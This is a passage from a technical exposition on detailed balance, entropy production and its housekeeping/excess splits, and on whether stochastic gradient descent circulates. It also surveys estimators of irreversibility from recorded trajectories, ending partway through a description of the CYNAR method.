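
$$F_i\,p=\sum_j\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\big(B_{ij}\,p\big),$$

where the matrix $B$ gives the strength and correlation of the kicks at each state. (This assumes the Itô convention, in which $F$ is the average velocity from the present state.) *Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature* (2025) notes that any density which satisfies this condition is stationary, but that a stationary density need not satisfy it.

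### Descent without noise

A system that moves downhill without noise has a potential, but it can't have detailed balance at the states it passes through. For example, suppose a chain always moves from state 3 to state 2, then to state 1, where it stays. The state's number is a potential that falls with every move. Detailed balance between 3 and 2 requires $\pi_3\times1=\pi_2\times0$, so $\pi_3$ must be zero. In the same way, $\pi_2$ must be zero, so the equations hold only if all the probability is on state 1.

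Noise makes detailed balance possible by letting the system climb the potential. In a reversible diffusion, the probability of a small climb of height $\Delta U$, relative to that of the reverse descent, is $e^{-\Delta U/D}$. For $\Delta U=1$, this is about 0.37 when $D=1$ and 0.00005 when $D=0.1$. However weak the noise is, climbs exactly balance descents because the system spends correspondingly more time at the bottom. At $D=0$ the system cannot climb, so descents have no reverse moves and no positive weights can balance them.

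This is also why Cruz de la Rosa and Guerrero-Poblete state the criterion in two parts: every possible transition must have a possible reverse, and the product of the transition probabilities round every cycle must be the same in both directions. The sliding chain fails the first part but satisfies the second trivially, because none of its cycles has a positive product in either direction. A chain that only steps clockwise round a ring fails both parts, with a product of 1 clockwise and 0 anticlockwise.

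For one-way systems, a more useful test is whether the chain can ever return to a state it has left. If it can't, we can number the states so that every move lowers the number, which is then a strict Lyapunov function. No such function exists if the chain can return. In real data, a reverse move may be possible but too rare to have appeared in the sample.

### Noise and momentum

A noisy system can have a potential and still violate detailed balance. *Stochastic Geometric Mechanics in Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* gives the example of a particle that moves in a potential $U$ with friction and random kicks, and whose state includes its position $x$ and velocity $v$. Its stationary density is proportional to $e^{-(U+v^2/2)/T}$, where $v^2/2$ is the kinetic energy and $T$ is the temperature. But the process isn't reversible in Kolmogorov's sense, because playing the recorded states in reverse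 order would show $x$ decreasing while $v$ is positive, which never happens in the original process.

Physicists deal with this by reversing the sign of the velocities along with the order of the states, and the particle passes that version of the test. So before applying the criterion to a learner with momentum, one has to decide which of its variables change sign when time runs backwards. An observer who doesn't know that one of the recorded variables is a velocity would find circulation and might wrongly conclude that no potential is involved.

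## Entropy production as a distance from gradient dynamics

Kolmogorov's criterion gives a separate affinity for every cycle, including cycles that the system almost never completes. *Entropy production* combines these affinities into one number by weighting each by how often the system completes the cycle. For a stationary system, this number is zero under detailed balance and grows with the speed of circulation. However, it does not reliably measure the distance between a system and the nearest gradient dynamics, because a system moving down a potential also produces entropy. So does a learner that only descends one loss, if its noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

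### Chains

Record a stationary chain for many steps, and compare the probability of the recorded sequence with the probability of the same states in reverse order. The logarithm of the ratio, divided by the number of steps, settles at the entropy production per step:

$$\sigma=\sum_{i,j}\pi_iP_{ij}\ln\frac{\pi_iP_{ij}}{\pi_jP_{ji}}=\frac12\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi_iP_{ij}-\pi_jP_{ji}\big)\ln\frac{\pi_iP_{ij}}{\pi_jP_{ji}}.$$

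The right-hand form comes from pairing each move with its reverse. In each term, the bracket and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative. The sum is therefore zero only if every bracket is zero, which is detailed balance. Kolchinsky, Dechant and colleagues (2024) use the same expression in *Generalized free energy and excess entropy production for active systems* for systems that jump at random times, with rates in place of probabilities and the current distribution in place of $\pi$.

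The circling chain steps clockwise with probability 0.6 and anticlockwise with probability 0.3. A clockwise step contributes $\ln2$ and an anticlockwise step $-\ln2$, so

$$\sigma=0.6\ln2-0.3\ln2=0.3\ln2\approx0.21$$

nats per step (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). After about 22 steps, the average log ratio reaches $\ln100$, so a typical recording is then about a hundred times more probable than its reverse. Counting by cycles gives the same answer, because the chain completes 0.1 net laps per step and each lap has the affinity $3\ln2$. If the chain moved only a tenth as often, the affinity would stay the same but the entropy production would fall to a tenth.

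A chain that sometimes makes a move with no possible reverse has infinite entropy production. This becomes a nuisance for real training algorithms.

### Diffusions

Now let the state vary continuously and follow

$$dx=F\,dt+\sqrt{2D}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ stands for independent random kicks and the matrix $D$ sets their strength in each direction. For now $D$ is the same at every state. Over a short time $dt$ the state moves by $F\,dt$ on average, with a random scatter whose covariance is $2D\,dt$.

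If $p$ is the current density of states, probability flows through each state at the average velocity

$$\nu=F-D\nabla\ln p.$$

A small displacement $dx$ is more probable than its reverse by the factor $e^{(D^{-1}F)\cdot dx}$. If we also count the densities at the two ends, the log ratio becomes $(D^{-1}F-\nabla\ln p)\cdot dx$, which is $(D^{-1}\nu)\cdot dx$. Averaging over all displacements gives the entropy production per unit time,

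$$\sigma=\big\langle\nu\cdot D^{-1}\nu\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over $p$. Like detailed balance, and unlike the asymmetry score $\alpha$, this number doesn't depend on the units.

For the spiral with noise of equal strength $D$ in both variables, the stationary density is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2D}$ for every $w$, as we saw, and inserting it gives $\nu=w(-y,x)$. Each coordinate has variance $D$, so the average of $r^2$ is $2D$ and

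$$\sigma=\frac{w^2\langle r^2\rangle}{D}=2w^2.$$

Weaker noise keeps the state closer to the origin, where it moves around the origin more slowly, but also makes the rotation easier to tell from chance. These two effects cancel exactly, so the entropy production rate does not depend on the noise strength. At $w=10$, the spiral produces 200 nats of entropy per unit time.

### Relaxation also produces entropy

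Take away the rotation and start many runs from a cloud of states that has the stationary spread but is centred at a distance $m$ from the origin. The field is $F=-(x,y)$, a pure gradient field. Because the cloud has its final shape, the spreading cancels the pull towards the cloud's own centre, and $\nu$ has length $m$ everywhere and points towards the origin. So

$$\sigma=\frac{m^2}{D}.$$

With $m=1$ and $D=0.1$, that is 10 nats per unit time, five times the rate for the stationary spiral with $w=1$. The distance $m$ shrinks exponentially, and the total entropy production over the relaxation is $m^2/2D$, or 5 nats. This equals the initial relative entropy between the cloud and the stationary distribution, because relative entropy falls at exactly the rate $\sigma$ for any diffusion with detailed balance.

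A training run that starts far from any minimum can therefore produce a great deal of entropy without circulating at all.

### The nearest gradient

To separate the two sources, look for the gradient that comes closest to $D^{-1}F$. Measure the distance with the density $p$ and the noise matrix $D$ as weights, and call the smallest value the *housekeeping part*:

$$\sigma_{\text{hk}}=\min_\varphi\big\langle(D^{-1}F-\nabla\varphi)\cdot D\,(D^{-1}F-\nabla\varphi)\big\rangle.$$

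Let $\varphi$ be the best function and $R=D^{-1}F-\nabla\varphi$ the remainder. Adding a small multiple of any function $h$ to $\varphi$ can't reduce the distance, so the first-order change $\langle R\cdot D\nabla h\rangle$ must be zero for every $h$. Integration by parts turns this into $\nabla\cdot(pDR)=0$, which means moving the states along $DR$ would leave $p$ unchanged.

Now write $D^{-1}\nu=R+\nabla(\varphi-\ln p)$ and insert it into the formula for $\sigma$. The cross term is zero, because the second piece is a gradient, and what remains is

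$$\sigma=\underbrace{\langle R\cdot DR\rangle}_{\text{housekeeping}}+\underbrace{\langle\nabla(\varphi-\ln p)\cdot D\nabla(\varphi-\ln p)\rangle}_{\text{excess}}.$$

Maes and Netočný reached this split by asking which force would produce the same change in $p$ with the least entropy. This force always comes from a potential, and the entropy it produces is the *excess part*. *Geometric decomposition of entropy production in out-of-equilibrium systems* (Dechant, Sasa and Ito, 2022) recast the split in terms of the smallest distance to a gradient. With equal noise, the closest gradient is given by the same weighted projection that Thornton and colleagues used to fit a potential to a score network.

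In a stationary state, $p$ no longer changes, so the excess part is zero and all the entropy production is housekeeping. The noisy spiral's whole distance from gradient dynamics is then $2w^2$. *Koopman Mode Decomposition of Thermodynamic Dissipation in Nonlinear Langevin Dynamics* (Sekizawa, Ito and Oizumi, 2026) splits the housekeeping part into oscillations, each contributing its angular frequency squared times its intensity. The spiral has angular frequency $w$ and total intensity 2, which gives $2w^2$.

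The distance also detects circulation that is not apparent from the Jacobian. The earlier field $(-y,x)/(r^2+0.01)$ has a nearly symmetric Jacobian on the unit circle. If an added pull towards that circle keeps the states near it and spreads them evenly around it, the circulating field is orthogonal to every gradient in the weighted sense. The whole circulating field then contributes to the housekeeping part, which is about $0.98/D$. Dechant and colleagues simulated a similar case, a particle on a ring with a shaken potential and a constant push, which has no potential on a ring. They computed both parts from the trajectories and the known push. The push dominated the entropy production when the shaking was slow, and the excess part dominated when it was fast.

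The housekeeping part is a minimum over functions $\varphi$, so any trial $\varphi$ gives an upper bound on it. A small bound shows that the housekeeping part is small, but a large one may only mean that the trial functions were poor.

### Two ways to split a spiral

Hatano and Sasa had proposed a different split. They define the housekeeping part as $\langle\nu^{\text{st}}\cdot D^{-1}\nu^{\text{st}}\rangle$, where $\nu^{\text{st}}$ is the velocity the flow would have in the system's eventual stationary state and the average is over the present density. The rest of the entropy production is the excess part.

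The two splits disagree for the spiral if its cloud starts off-centre. The velocity is $\nu=w(-y,x)-c$, where $c$ is the centre of the cloud, at a distance $m$ from the origin. Working out the averages gives

| | Housekeeping | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Maes-Netočný | $2w^2$ | $(1+w^2)\,m^2/D$ |
| Hatano-Sasa | $2w^2+w^2m^2/D$ | $m^2/D$ |

With $w=1$, $m=1$ and $D=0.1$, the total entropy production is 22 nats per unit time. Maes and Netočný's method assigns 2 nats to housekeeping, and Hatano and Sasa's assigns 12. The difference of 10 comes from the sideways motion that all the states in the cloud share. At any given moment, a potential shaped like a tilted plane can explain this uniform motion. Hatano and Sasa's method attributes it to the rotation because the same dynamics would make the stationary cloud rotate.

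Dechant and colleagues prove that the Maes-Netočný housekeeping part is never larger than the housekeeping part of the other split. This follows because the other split also subtracts a gradient, which need not be the closest one. In the follow-up *Geometric decomposition of entropy production into excess, housekeeping and coupling parts*, Dechant, Sasa and Ito (2022) treat the difference between the two housekeeping parts as a third part that comes from the interplay of relaxation and rotation.

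The smaller number can be misleading in a search for a hidden objective. The tilted plane that explains the cloud's motion has to change direction as the cloud moves round the origin, which no fixed potential does. If the cloud also has only a hundredth of the stationary cloud's variance, the Maes-Netočný housekeeping part falls to $0.02w^2$, although the rule of motion hasn't changed. A small value from a tight, moving cloud is therefore weak evidence of a potential. It's better to wait for the stationary state, where both methods agree, or to spread the starting states widely.

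The main advantage of the Maes-Netočný split is that it requires only the present density and field, so it can be used when waiting for a stationary state isn't possible. Kolchinsky and colleagues criticise the Hatano-Sasa split for depending on a stationary state that the system may never reach, and they extend the Maes-Netočný split to chains and chemical reactions. They define the excess part through the function of the state whose average changes fastest relative to its random fluctuations. In a stationary state no average changes, so the excess part is zero, as it is in the Hatano-Sasa split.

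### A false alarm

As we saw, uneven noise can make a learner with a single loss violate detailed balance. All the entropy it then produces in its stationary state is housekeeping entropy.

Consider a learner that descends the quadratic loss $L=x^2+xy+y^2$, whose matrix of second derivatives, or *Hessian*, is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The field $F=-(2x+y,\ x+2y)$ is the negative gradient of $L$. But if the noise has strength 1 in $x$ and 3 in $y$, the cross-derivatives of $D^{-1}F$ are unequal, at $-1$ and $-\tfrac13$.

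To find the entropy production, we need the stationary covariance $S$ of the states, which solves $HS+SH=2D$:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac56&-\tfrac23\\[2pt]-\tfrac23&\tfrac{11}6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nu=-Hx+DS^{-1}x=\tfrac1{13}\,(-4x-5y,\ \ 11x+4y).$$

(In the formula for $\nu$, the $x$ next to a matrix stands for the whole state.) The averages of the squared components of $\nu$ are $\tfrac5{26}$ and $\tfrac{11}{26}$, and dividing by the noise strengths gives

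$$\sigma=\frac5{26}+\frac13\cdot\frac{11}{26}=\frac13$$

nat per unit time, all of it housekeeping.

The rotation comes from the unequal noise. If a kick moves the state up to $(0,1)$, the slope pushes it down and to the left, so it starts to turn anticlockwise around the origin. If a kick moves it right to $(1,0)$, the slope pushes it left and down, which turns it clockwise. With equal noise the two effects would cancel, but here the vertical kicks are stronger, so the net rotation is anticlockwise. The rotation is slow. A full lap of the average flow takes about 13 time units, while the slope pulls the average state most of the way back to the minimum within one or two, so a single run would not look like it was going in circles.

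A small entropy production isn't a reliable sign of a false alarm, though. If the noise strengths are 1 and $d$, the same calculation gives

$$\sigma=\frac{(d-1)^2}{4d}.$$

At $d=100$ the entropy production rate is 24.5 nats per unit time, the same as for a spiral with $w=3.5$ and equal noise in all directions, even though the learner has only one loss function.

Conversely, the field $(-x-\tfrac14Y,\ -Y-x)$ from the discussion of units fails the Jacobian test but produces no entropy if the noise strengths are 1 and 4. A comparison of all these cases shows how little the two tests constrain each other:

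| Field | Noise | Is $F$ a gradient? | Entropy production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent on $x^2+xy+y^2$ | 1 and 1 | yes | 0 |
| Descent on $x^2+xy+y^2$ | 1 and 3 | yes | 1/3 |
| Descent on $x^2+xy+y^2$ | proportional to $H$ | yes | 0 |
| $(-x-\tfrac14Y,\ -Y-x)$ | 1 and 4 | no | 0 |
| Spiral | 1 and 1 | no | $2w^2$ |

Entropy production indicates whether the motion is steepest descent in the metric set by the noise. Testing whether $F$ is a gradient in the original coordinates requires estimating $F$ separately from $D$ and checking the Jacobian or circulation of $F$.

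### Does stochastic gradient descent circulate?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. The average step follows the exact slope, and the variation between batches acts as noise. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and batches of $S$ examples, the diffusion matrix $D$ is approximately $\eta/2S$ times the covariance of the gradients of single examples. This covariance is much larger in some directions than in others, which led to the idea that SGD moves in loops.

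Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the gradient covariance in small image classifiers and found that its rank was about 0.3% to 2% of its dimension. They then defined a potential $\Phi$ from the logarithm of the stationary density and split the motion of SGD into a part driven by $\Phi$ and a remaining force $j$ that circulates. According to the paper, uneven noise makes $j$ non-zero, and the most likely trajectories are closed loops.

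The current $j$ can be zero even when the noise is uneven. Suppose that $D=cH$ near a minimum, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. Then $D^{-1}F=-D^{-1}Hx=-x/c$, which is a gradient, so there is no current however elongated $H$ is. The stationary distribution is round even if the valley is long and narrow, so $\Phi$ differs from the loss, as Chaudhari and Soatto say it should. A mismatch between $\Phi$ and the loss therefore doesn't imply a current. With constant noise and a quadratic loss, there is a current only if $D$ and $H$ do not commute, as in the false alarm above.

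Noise proportional to the Hessian is a serious possibility for SGD. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) derives it as a good approximation near a minimum when regularisation is weak. However, *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes experiments in which the noise only partly resembles the Hessian, and discusses an approximation in which its strength also rises with the loss. This dependence on the loss brings the circulation back. If $D$ is the loss $L(x)$ times $H$, the reversibility condition for noise that varies between states requires $x/L(x)$ to be a gradient, and for a quadratic loss this holds only if the valley curves equally in all directions. So SGD probably does circulate a little near most minima, but strongly uneven curvature alone isn't enough to tell how much.

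It is also doubtful that a circulating force implies closed loops. Chaudhari and Soatto assume $\nabla\cdot j=0$, but stationarity only guarantees $\nabla\cdot(pj)=0$. Even under their assumption, trajectories need not close in more than two dimensions. For example, a state that rotates in one plane with frequency 1 and in another with frequency $\sqrt2$ never returns exactly to its starting point, although the field has zero divergence.

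Their clearest example of a limit cycle has two variables and two valleys, and the state ends up circling the saddle between them. The noise is equal in all directions. The rotation comes from a term they add to the drift by hand, so the field they label $\nabla f$ isn't the gradient of any loss. The example illustrates what happened to the spiral, but SGD on a fixed loss can't produce rotation in this way.

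Chaudhari and Soatto also looked for loops in a real network, by training a small classifier of 7×7-pixel digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weight changes had low-frequency components, and the weights stayed correlated over long times, which they contrast with Brownian motion. But weights in a flat valley stay correlated for a long time without any rotation. And a single weight's frequency spectrum is the same if the recording is reversed, so it can't show which way the weights rotate. A sharp peak could still have ruled out detailed balance, but they report that the low-frequency modes are not sharp peaks. Slow descent would also add power at low frequencies, and the full gradient shrank by about a factor of three during the run.

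Later work has mostly kept a weaker version of the claim. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) proves that SGD does not satisfy detailed balance in general, though the violation could be very small.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed training five image networks that had already converged. The networks kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and their squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps. To explain this, they model SGD as a particle with a position and a velocity, and find currents in the joint space of position and velocity. They also assume that the noise covariance commutes with the Hessian, so the model separates into independent noisy springs along the eigenvectors the two matrices share. Like the particle with momentum discussed earlier, each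 spring passes the detailed-balance test if its velocity changes sign when time is reversed, so the motion of the weights alone would be statistically the same forwards and backwards.

*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) gives the current a larger role. It splits the driving force of training into three parts: the noise matrix times the slope of a potential, a rotational flux, and a correction for noise that varies. It predicts that the flux pulls networks out of local attractors. The false alarm shows that such a flux can coexist with a single loss. In that example, the rotational part $\nu$ has a curl of $16/13$ and the part driven by the stationary density has a curl of $-16/13$. The two parts add up to the slope of the loss, which has no curl. The flux depends on how we split the motion, so we can't treat it as a second force that competes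 with the loss.

Like the earlier papers, the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) attributes persistent currents to a mismatch between the loss gradient and the noise. It also reports an argument that these currents help a network explore wide valleys. It notes that most rigorous results still approximate SGD's discrete steps as a continuous diffusion, and that physicists have recently derived exact stationary distributions for one simple family, diagonal linear networks. Despite these currents, the average update is still a gradient field. Uneven noise is enough to explain any circulation of SGD on a fixed loss, so the circulation is no evidence that training is minimizing anything else.

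### Irreversible steps on a gradient

Entropy production is hard even to define for real training runs. If the noise covers only 1% of the directions, $D$ has no inverse. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe another problem in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*. With a finite data set, a single SGD step can reach only finitely many points, and the probability of stepping straight back is often zero, in which case the usual formula gives infinity.

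They work around this by studying the update itself. Let one step change the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta U(\theta)$, where $U$ could be the gradient of a loss. Take one step forward, and then one step with the sign of $\eta$ reversed. On the loss $x^2/2$ with $\eta=0.1$, the forward step leads from 1 to 0.9. The reverse step adds $0.1\times0.9$ and ends at 0.99, so it misses the starting point by 0.01. In general, the miss is

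$$\eta^2JU=2\eta\,\nabla\phi,\qquad \phi=\frac\eta4\|U\|^2,$$

up to smaller terms, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $U$. The equality needs $J$ to be symmetric, since only then is $JU$ the gradient of $\tfrac12\|U\|^2$.

The same $\phi$ appears when we ask which continuous motion the steps follow. Gradient descent with finite steps is, to leading order, exact descent on

$$L+\frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

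In the example, the modified loss is $1.05\,x^2/2$, and descending it for a time of 0.1 takes $x$ from 1 to 0.9003, close to the true value of 0.9. Descending the original loss for the same time would give 0.905. The extra term penalises steep places, so finite steps favour flatter regions. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, SGD with random batches adds a similar penalty on the squared gradients of the batches, and this penalty grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

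To connect $\phi$ with entropy production, Ziyin and colleagues add artificial noise of variance $s^2$ to every parameter at each step, so that every move has a possible reverse. The entropy production per step is then about

$$\frac{2\eta^2\|U\|^2}{s^2}.$$

It grows without limit as the artificial noise vanishes, so they multiply it by $s^2$ before taking the limit, which leaves $8\eta\phi$.

This is the squared drift divided by the noise, the same quantity as $m^2/D$ for the relaxing cloud. It is positive wherever the loss has a slope, even for a perfectly conservative learner. It measures how strongly the steps push in one direction, or equivalently how much their finite size alters the path. It can't measure how much of the motion circulates, because the derivation assumes a symmetric Jacobian, which rules out circulation of the average update. To leading order, the finite steps only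 replace one potential with another, so dynamics that are irreversible in this sense can still have a potential.

Ziyin and colleagues also tested a prediction of the theory. They trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of symbols, with 5% of the target symbols replaced at random, and raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold after 1,000 steps. The larger learning rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a linear model it led to larger ones. This is consistent with a penalty on large updates that matters most when there are many low-loss states. But the test covered only one small network on one task, and it used the Adam optimiser, whose updates need not have the symmetric Jacobian that the theory requires.

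The assumption matters for the spiral. Finite steps change the inward pull there by the fraction $\eta(1-w^2)/2$, whereas $(\eta/4)\|U\|^2$ would imply a change of $\eta(1+w^2)/2$. The true change is negative when $w>1$, so finite steps then slow the approach to the origin, but the formula predicts that they speed it up.

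## What trajectories can and cannot reveal

We calculated the noisy spiral's entropy production from a formula for its field, but an outside observer has only recordings. Some kinds of recording can't show circulation. A single smooth path always fits some potential, and snapshots of a settled population look the same with and without rotation. Recordings of many repeated movements are more informative, but many estimators are biased towards finding circulation, and unobserved variables can hide it.

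### One path without noise

If a noise-free trajectory $c(t)$ keeps moving and never revisits a state, some potential $U$ explains it, however much it twists. We can construct $U$ by making it fall along the path at the rate $\|c'(t)\|^2$ and keeping it level perpendicular to the path. Then $-\nabla U$ equals the velocity at each point of the path. Because the path never meets itself, these conditions never conflict, and we can extend $U$ smoothly to the remaining states.

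For the spiral, the squared speed is $(1+w^2)r^2$, so this $U$ falls $1+w^2$ times as fast as $r^2/2$. At $w=10$, a state that starts at $r=1$ reaches $r=0.53$ after one lap. Over that lap, $r^2/2$ drops by 0.36 and $U$ drops by 36. This $U$ is shaped like a long winding groove, and the recording is consistent with it. A second path that starts between the turns can have its own groove, as can any finite number of paths that don't touch.

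To rule out such grooves, we have to assume something about the field between the paths. If we assume it is linear, a single path is enough, because the velocities at two states in different directions from the origin determine all four entries of the Jacobian. The evidence for rotation then depends on this assumption as much as on the data.

### Snapshots of a population

Measuring which genes are active in a cell usually destroys the cell, so biologists can measure thousands of cells, but each only once. Weinreb and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such snapshots can't reveal circulation because, as we saw with the noisy spiral, rotation along the contours of the density leaves the density unchanged.

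Baiesi and Di Terlizzi (2026), in *CYNAR*, describe a particle in an elongated trap with the potential $(\alpha x^2+y^2)/2$, plus a force of strength $\Phi$ that pushes it around the trap's elliptical contours. With noise of strength 1 in both directions, the particle's entropy production is $(1+\alpha)\Phi^2$, but its stationary density doesn't depend on $\Phi$. The same cloud of points is therefore compatible with zero entropy production or any positive amount.

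Snapshots at several times give some help if the population is still changing. Over a short interval, a force with a potential can always produce the observed change in density, as Maes and Netočný's split showed. Only a longer series can count against a potential, and then only if we assume that the potential stays fixed while the population changes.

### Counting transitions

We can apply Kolmogorov's criterion to recordings that follow the same individual from one moment to the next. Suppose we start the circling chain 100 times in each of its three states and record the next step. From each state, we expect about 60 clockwise steps, 30 anticlockwise steps and 10 on which the chain stays put. The estimated affinity is the sum of three log ratios, $3\ln(60/30)\approx2.08$.

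The sampling error of this estimate follows from the counts. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from $i$ to $j$, the variance of the estimated affinity is approximately

$$\sum_{\text{edges of the cycle}}\left(\frac1{n_{ij}}+\frac1{n_{ji}}\right)=3\left(\frac1{60}+\frac1{30}\right)=0.15.$$

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.39. The estimate is more than five standard errors from zero, so 300 recorded steps are ample here.

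Weaker circulation takes more data to detect. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, the affinity would be 0.67 and its standard error would be 0.37. Detecting the circulation four times out of five at the usual 5% level would take about 240 departures from each state.

Affinity estimates are least reliable when some moves are rare, because the smallest counts contribute most of the variance. A reverse move with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 departures, and its absence makes the estimated affinity infinite. Adding half a count to every total keeps the estimate finite, but its value then depends heavily on the amount added. With 60 moves one way and none the other, adding half a count gives a log ratio of $\ln(60.5/0.5)\approx4.8$, whereas adding a whole count gives 4.1.

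The number of cycles we test also matters. Ten fully connected states have 36 independent cycles, of which about two will fail at the 5% level by chance even if the chain is reversible. Picking the most lopsided cycle after seeing the data makes a false positive even more likely, which will matter for the study of language-model agents. We can avoid the problem with a single joint test, in which we fit the best reversible chain and the best unrestricted chain to the same counts and double the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the chain is reversible and the counts are large, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each independent cycle.

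### The upward bias and the reversible null model

The obvious way to estimate entropy production is to insert observed frequencies into its formula, which statisticians call a *plug-in* estimate. For a run of $n$ steps,

$$\hat\sigma=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i,j}(n_{ij}-n_{ji})\ln\frac{n_{ij}}{n_{ji}}.$$

No term can be negative, so sampling errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The estimate is positive even for a reversible chain, unless every pair of counts matches exactly.

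A ring of three states shows the size of this bias. The chain steps in each direction with probability 0.45, so there is no circulation on average. After $n$ steps, its net number of laps $W$ has mean zero and variance $n/10$. Each pair of neighbours has about $W$ more moves one way than the other, out of a total of about $0.3n$, and the formula gives roughly $20W^2/n^2$, which averages $2/n$.

For a long run of $n$ steps from any reversible chain with $k$ independent cycles, the bias is about $2k/n$. Ten fully connected states have $k=36$, so 1,000 steps give an average estimate of 0.072 nats per step when the true value is zero. With 100 fully connected states, even 100,000 steps give an average of about 0.1, which is half the true value for the circling chain.

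A *reversible null model* measures the bias directly. For a long stationary run, replacing the counts $n_{ij}$ and $n_{ji}$ with their average gives transition probabilities that satisfy detailed balance. We can then use these probabilities to simulate many runs of the same length and apply the same estimator to each. The mean of the simulated estimates is the bias to subtract, and their spread shows how unusual the real estimate would be if the dynamics were reversible. In the example with ten states and 1,000 steps, an estimate of 0.08 would be unremarkable, but 0.12 would be strong evidence of circulation.

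If the data consist of many separate stationary runs, we can repeatedly reverse each run with probability one half and recompute the estimate. Under detailed balance, every run is as probable as its reverse, so the estimate from the original data should look typical of the recomputed ones. This test works even if the next step depends on more than the present state.

### Longer sequences and neural networks

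When the next step depends on the past, pairs of states miss some of the irreversibility, and we have to compare longer sequences with their reversals. Kapustin, Ghosal and Bisker (2022), in *Utilizing time-series measurements for entropy production estimation in partially observed systems*, describe how to do this by counting. For each length $m$, compute

$$D_m=\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_m}p(x_1,\dots,x_m)\ln\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_m)}{p(x_m,\dots,x_1)}.$$

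The increase $D_m-D_{m-1}$ approaches the irreversibility per step as $m$ grows. Long sequences are too rare to count reliably, since ten states already allow a million possible sequences of length six. One therefore fits a curve to the increases for short sequences and extrapolates it.

A neural network can replace the counting. The estimator called RNEEP trains a network $h$ that assigns a number to each sequence $x$, and takes the difference $S(x)=h(x)-h(\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is the reversed sequence. Training makes the average of

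$$S(x)-e^{-S(x)}$$

as large as possible. (Kapustin and colleagues print a minimum, but the derivation requires a maximum.) To see why this works, consider one sequence with probability $p$ whose reverse has probability $q$. Together they contribute $(p-q)S-pe^{-S}-qe^{S}$, which is largest when $S=\ln(p/q)$. The average of $S$ is then exactly the log ratio we want.

Networks can generalise between similar sequences, but they can also memorise chance patterns in the training data, which produces the same upward bias as counting. Testing on fresh recordings removes this bias. For any fixed network, the average of the training objective plus one can't exceed the true irreversibility of the sequences, so on fresh data it estimates a lower bound.

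Kapustin and colleagues compared these methods on simulated runs of about ten million states. Their main example had four states, two of which the observer couldn't tell apart. RNEEP and the counting method mostly agreed, since they use the same information. When the researchers tuned the system so that no net current was visible, the counting method still gave positive values, and they attributed this to the method's bias.

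### Bounds from fluctuating currents

Another approach avoids estimating any probabilities. Choose a quantity $J$ that changes sign when a recording runs backwards, such as the net number of laps, and measure it over many periods of length $T$. For stationary diffusions and for chains that jump at random times, the *thermodynamic uncertainty relation* states that

$$\sigma T\ \ge\ \frac{2\langle J\rangle^2}{\operatorname{Var}J}.$$

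A steady current with small fluctuations is therefore possible only if entropy production is high.

The gap between the bound and the true $\sigma$ depends on $J$ and $T$. For the noisy spiral, let $J$ be twice the area that the state sweeps out around the origin. Over very short periods, the bound equals the true value, $2w^2$. Over long periods, it falls to $2w^2/(1+w^2)$, because the state sweeps out area faster when it is far from the origin, and this variation in speed adds to the variance of $J$. At $w=10$, the long-period bound is 1.98, while the true value is 200.

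This form of the bound isn't valid for chains that move in fixed time steps. For the circling chain, the displacement per step has mean 0.3 and variance 0.81, so the formula would require an entropy production of at least 0.222, but the true value is 0.208. Nitzan, Ghosal and Bisker (2022) point out in *Universal bounds on entropy production inferred from observed statistics* that the bound is zero, and therefore uninformative, if no net current is visible.

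### Estimating the field

For a continuous state, we can also reconstruct the field, a step known as *force inference*, and then apply the tests to it. We write each component of $F$ as a weighted sum of simple functions of the state, such as $1$, $x$, $y$ and $xy$. We choose the weights that best predict the average displacement per unit time, and estimate the noise matrix $D$ from the remaining scatter. This gives $F$ and $D$ separately, so we can test whether $F$ itself is a gradient, which we can't determine from the entropy production alone. The result depends on the choice of functions. If they allow only gradient fields, the fitted field will never circulate, even if $F$ does.

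The accuracy depends on how long the recording is. For the noisy spiral, the standard error of the estimated $w$ is about $1/\sqrt T$ after a time $T$, whatever the noise strength. Measuring the position more often during that time doesn't reduce the error, because over a shorter interval the random kicks are larger relative to the motion we want to measure. Detecting $w=0.1$ four times out of five requires a recording of about 800 time units, where one unit is the time the pull takes to shrink the distance to the origin by a factor of 2.7.

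A simpler method divides the space into cells and averages the observed velocity in each. Inserting these averages into $\sigma=\langle\nu\cdot D^{-1}\nu\rangle$ gives an estimate of $\sigma$, but it squares the sampling errors, so they again add up instead of cancelling. Baiesi and Di Terlizzi's formula for a single cell implies a total bias on the order of the number of variables times the number of cells, divided by $T$. Smaller cells describe the flow in more detail but increase the bias, and there is no reliable rule for choosing their size.

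### CYNAR

Baiesi and Di Terlizzi's own method, which they released in September 2026, obtains the entropy production from quantities that don't depend on the direction of time. It works as follows:

1. Compute the correlations $C^{ij}(t)$ between variable $i$ at one moment and variable $j$ a time $t$ earlier, and average $C^{ij}$ with $C^{ji}$.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these at short times, leaving out the very shortest, where measurement noise does most harm. The slope of the curve at $t=0$ is $-D$. Let $\ddot C$ be its second derivative there.
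3. Estimate the density $p$ by counting points in cells, and compute its score, $s=\nabla\ln p$.
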